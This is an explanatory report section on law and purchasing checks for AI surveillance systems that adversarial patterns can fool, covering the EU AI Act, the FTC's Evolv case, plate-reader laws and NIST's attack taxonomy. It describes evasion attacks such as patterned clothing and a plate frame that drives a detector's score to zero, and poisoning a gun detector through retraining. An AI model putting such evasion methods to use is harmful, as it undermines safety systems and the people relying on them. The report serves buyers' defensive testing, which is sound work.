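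## What rules and purchasing checks apply to surveillance systems?

No rule in force in December 2026 appears to require surveillance systems to withstand patterns designed to fool them. The EU's AI Act will require this of face recognition and some other systems from December 2027, but the European Commission's draft guidance leaves out weapon detectors and plate readers. In the United States, enforcement so far has come mainly from consumer protection law, which punishes exaggerated claims but sets no minimum standard. Buyers therefore have to do most of the checking themselves.

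### The EU's robustness duty

The AI Act puts its most detailed requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, which the European Commission has published online, sets requirements for their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Makers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by its surroundings. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses, and "where appropriate" the maker must take measures against adversarial examples.

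The article covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs, much as the vehicle standards cover them in separate documents. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), conclude that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to performance. If a patterned scarf defeats a face recognition system, the maker has a duty to address the problem whether the wearer chose the scarf for warmth or to avoid being recognised.

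It is much less clear how much resilience is enough. The article sets no acceptable attack success rate and doesn't mention printed patterns, so a maker could test only faint changes to image files and argue that this was appropriate.

Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a maker who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The first standard, on quality management, was listed in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. It covers adversarial examples, according to *Artificial intelligence* by DIN, the German standards body, and its planned publication date is 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. A standard for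 measuring the accuracy of computer vision was still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

The EU postponed the duty, which was due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were delayed. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as face recognition and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that buys face recognition in early 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the maker has to meet Article 15, unless the city writes the same requirements into the contract.

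The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to vehicle approval law. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, such product laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Article 15. European car approval rules may therefore eventually include a duty to consider adversarial examples, but the regulation gives no date.

### Which surveillance systems count as high-risk?

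The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version yet.

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that compare passers-by's faces or gait with a database | Yes | Identifies people from their bodies at a distance |
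| Software that follows someone in a red scarf | No | Clothing is not biometric data |
| Plate reader searching for a particular vehicle | No | Identifies a vehicle |
| Detector for weapons or suspicious parcels | No | Identifies objects |
| Detector for raised arms or a pose that suggests a weapon | Generally no | Assesses behaviour without identifying anyone |
| System meant to decide when or where to send police | Yes | Directs emergency services |

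The last row could cover some weapon detectors. A system is high-risk if it is intended to decide when or where to send responders, but not if it only warns of an emergency. The draft doesn't apply this distinction to gun detection. By its logic, a product that shows a picture to school staff would probably not be high-risk, but one sold as a way to send police automatically probably would be. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take the second product out of the high-risk class. Selling the detector and the dispatch software as separate parts of one system wouldn't either, because the Commission would assess them together.

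Classifying systems by the data they use keeps harmless products outside the rules, such as a supermarket camera that checks whether an item went into a basket. But it works poorly for gun detection, since the Kenwood alert involved no biometric data and police still handcuffed a student. The Commission acknowledges that plate readers can later "create risks of surveillance overreach" if police use the records to reconstruct people's journeys. Data protection and product liability law still apply to these systems, but neither explicitly requires makers to test for adversarial examples.

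### The Evolv case

In the most relevant American case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Evolv Technologies in November 2024 of making false claims about its Express walk-through scanners. The scanners use sensors and AI to look for weapons, and more than 800 schools had them. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

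In October 2022, according to the FTC, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The agency doesn't define that rate. If it means that half of all alarms were false, the other half were for real weapons, which is implausible in a school. If it means that half of the people walking through set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop 500 of them each morning. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but warned customers that it would still miss some and might require more staff.

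Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company may not make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. A school could not cancel if it had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after it started using them. The FTC presumably reasoned that these customers had seen how the product worked before committing more money.

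Evolv said it was pleased that the agency had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*. That description is fair, because the case was about advertising. The order binds only Evolv and doesn't require its scanners to find any particular share of weapons. Evolv had to send the FTC a sworn compliance report a year later and must report certain corporate changes until December 2034, but the order doesn't require it to publish those reports.

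New York City police tried the same scanners in subway stations in the summer of 2024 and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. Such public figures are rare. False alarms made up 4.3% of scans but about 91% of alarms, assuming the only other alarms were for the knives. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 4.3% false alarm rate to a buyer who takes it to mean that 4.3% of alarms are false.

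### State rules on cameras

American states have done more to regulate camera networks than weapon detection. For weapon detection, they have mostly paid for equipment or, like Maryland, commissioned studies. New York State banned face recognition in schools in 2023. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits what police can use plate readers for and generally requires them to delete the data after 21 days. Before stopping a car because of an alert, officers there must check that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry, or have some other reason for suspicion. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle.

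None of this makes the cameras harder to fool. But Virginia's check limits the harm from a misread plate, whether the cause is dirt or someone's sticker, because an officer who looks at the plate can see that the reading is wrong.

### Is a pattern around a licence plate legal?

Max Harari presents his patterned plate frame as a legal way to avoid plate readers. Blaze Media reports that the pattern cut a detector's score for the plate from 0.84 to zero, though Harari had not tried it on a real Flock camera. People can still read the plate, so the frame would probably satisfy a law that only requires the plate to be visible and legible.

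California goes further and bans frames and other devices that impair the recognition of a plate by electronic devices that police or toll operators use. Harari's frame would break that rule if it worked as intended, even if a person could read the plate clearly. It is less certain whether the rule also protects a camera run by a homeowners' association. In 2025, Florida made it a misdemeanour to attach material on or around a plate that interferes with its "detectability" or with recording its details. That law also seems to cover the frame.

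The rule in Great Britain bars drivers from treating a number plate in a way that makes the characters harder to distinguish by eye or spoils a photograph of them. It might not cover a pattern that confuses only the software, because the photograph would still be good, so a prosecutor might have to rely on some other offence.

Enforcement would be difficult even where the law is clear. An officer can see that a plate is covered in mud, but would need to test a patterned frame on a plate reader to show that it interferes with one. Plate laws also don't apply to a patterned shirt, or to a car wrap like noRecognition's that leaves the plate uncovered.

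### What NIST says about defences

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, known as AI 100-2, is voluntary, but it gives buyers a vocabulary for questioning vendors. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For systems that classify or detect, it describes three main kinds:

- **Evasion** changes what a finished model receives. A shirt that hides its wearer from a camera is an example.
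- **Poisoning** corrupts the model or its training data. If a vendor retrains its gun detector on cancelled alerts, someone who keeps setting it off with a realistic toy might teach it to ignore similar guns.
- **Privacy attacks** extract information about the model or the data behind it, such as whether a particular person's photograph was used in training.

NIST describes the same failures and drawbacks in these defences as the research covered earlier. Making a model more robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy, so an organisation has to decide which matters more for its purpose. NIST doesn't certify products against the taxonomy. A vendor that says it "follows NIST" should be able to say which attacks it tested, how much the testers knew about the model and how often the attacks succeeded.

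### What to ask for before buying

The table turns past failures and official advice into conditions that a school or city could put in a contract.

| Subject | What to require | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests by qualified people, carried out and evaluated objectively with accepted methods | The FTC's order holds Evolv's claims to this standard |
| Settings | Missed weapons and false alarms measured at the same sensitivity | Evolv's false alarms rose when a school raised the sensitivity |
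| Everyday objects | Trials with the site's own bags, bottles, binders and laptops, held at awkward angles | Harmless objects set off the systems at Kenwood, Hempfield and Evolv's customers |
| Deliberate tricks | Trials with replica guns and patterned clothing, plus plain clothing for comparison | NIST's taxonomy treats evasion as a main type of attack |
| Calling the police | A short list of people who may act on an alert | Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and the inspector general advised reconsidering that number |
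| Cancellations | A notice that every recipient and the police dispatcher will see | The Kenwood principal missed the cancellation |
| Switching off | Limits agreed in advance, with a right to end the contract | Hempfield's detector fell well short of the hoped-for 95% accuracy |

The row on settings matters because a vendor can otherwise quote its detection rate at high sensitivity and its false alarm rate at low sensitivity. The FTC said in a court filing, quoted by NBC Chicago, that detection by Evolv's scanners "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user".

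The number of trials also matters. A detector that finds all 30 guns in a test could still miss nearly 10% of guns in use, because a detector with that miss rate would pass the test about one time in 20. If it finds all 300 guns in a larger test, the same reasoning lowers that figure to about 1%. Thirty pictures of one pistol in one corridor don't count as 30 independent trials, so testers need to vary the gun, the person holding it, the camera and the light.

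The buyer should ask for the number of false alerts per camera per day and multiply it by the number of cameras. One false alert per camera per month adds up to about seven a day in a school with 200 cameras and about 233 a day in a district with 7,000. At two minutes each, a reviewer would spend nearly eight hours a day on the district's false alerts. The rate should come from a pilot on the buyer's own cameras, because lighting and camera angles differ between buildings.

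### How much would a deliberate attack add?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a district's reviewers receive ten alerts a day, or 3,650 a year, and wrongly pass one false alert in 1,000 to the police. Officers will confront someone over a harmless object about four times a year. If the software also finds four real guns a year, and staff would have found two of those anyway, the district finds two more guns a year than it would have without the software and has about four mistaken confrontations. If reviewers made a tenth as many mistakes, there would be one mistaken confrontation about every three years.

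Suppose someone deliberately causes ten extra alerts a year. Patterns that fool only the software would add one mistaken confrontation a century, because reviewers would pass those alerts on no more often than usual. Replica guns that fool the reviewers half the time would add five a year. For this kind of attack, the district would gain far more from training reviewers and giving them video than from a detector that resists printed patterns.

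Hiding attacks must be weighed differently, because reviewers never see a gun that the software misses. But someone can already hide a gun from a camera by putting it in a bag, so resistance to patterns adds little here too. That resistance matters more for face recognition or a perimeter camera, where an intruder has a reason to walk past in view and a bag wouldn't help.

### After the system is switched on

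A written rule about cancellations is not enough. Simpson reports that, according to the students' complaint, the officers who came to Kenwood had not seen the cancellation either. A district can test whether cancellations reach people by running a drill that involves no real police response. Staff send a marked test alert, cancel it, and time how long the cancellation takes to appear on each recipient's phone and on the dispatcher's screen. If a principal is likely to open alerts from a text message, the drill should use text messages too.

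The district also needs to decide in advance what would make it switch the system off. Reasonable triggers might be a month in which false alerts exceed the agreed limit, a test weapon that the software misses repeatedly, or any police response to a cancelled alert. Without such limits, staff tend to respond to each failure by changing a setting. After the stabbing in 2022, the school did this to reduce the number of missed knives, and the system then produced a large number of false alarms. Staff should record every change of sensitivity and repeat the tests afterwards, because the earlier results no longer apply.

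Hempfield could easily stop using the system because it was only a test site. Many of Evolv's customers had signed multi-year contracts, and the FTC's order allowed only some of them to cancel. A buyer that wants the option to cancel early should negotiate it before signing, and should plan for when the system is switched off, for example by adding staff at the entrances.
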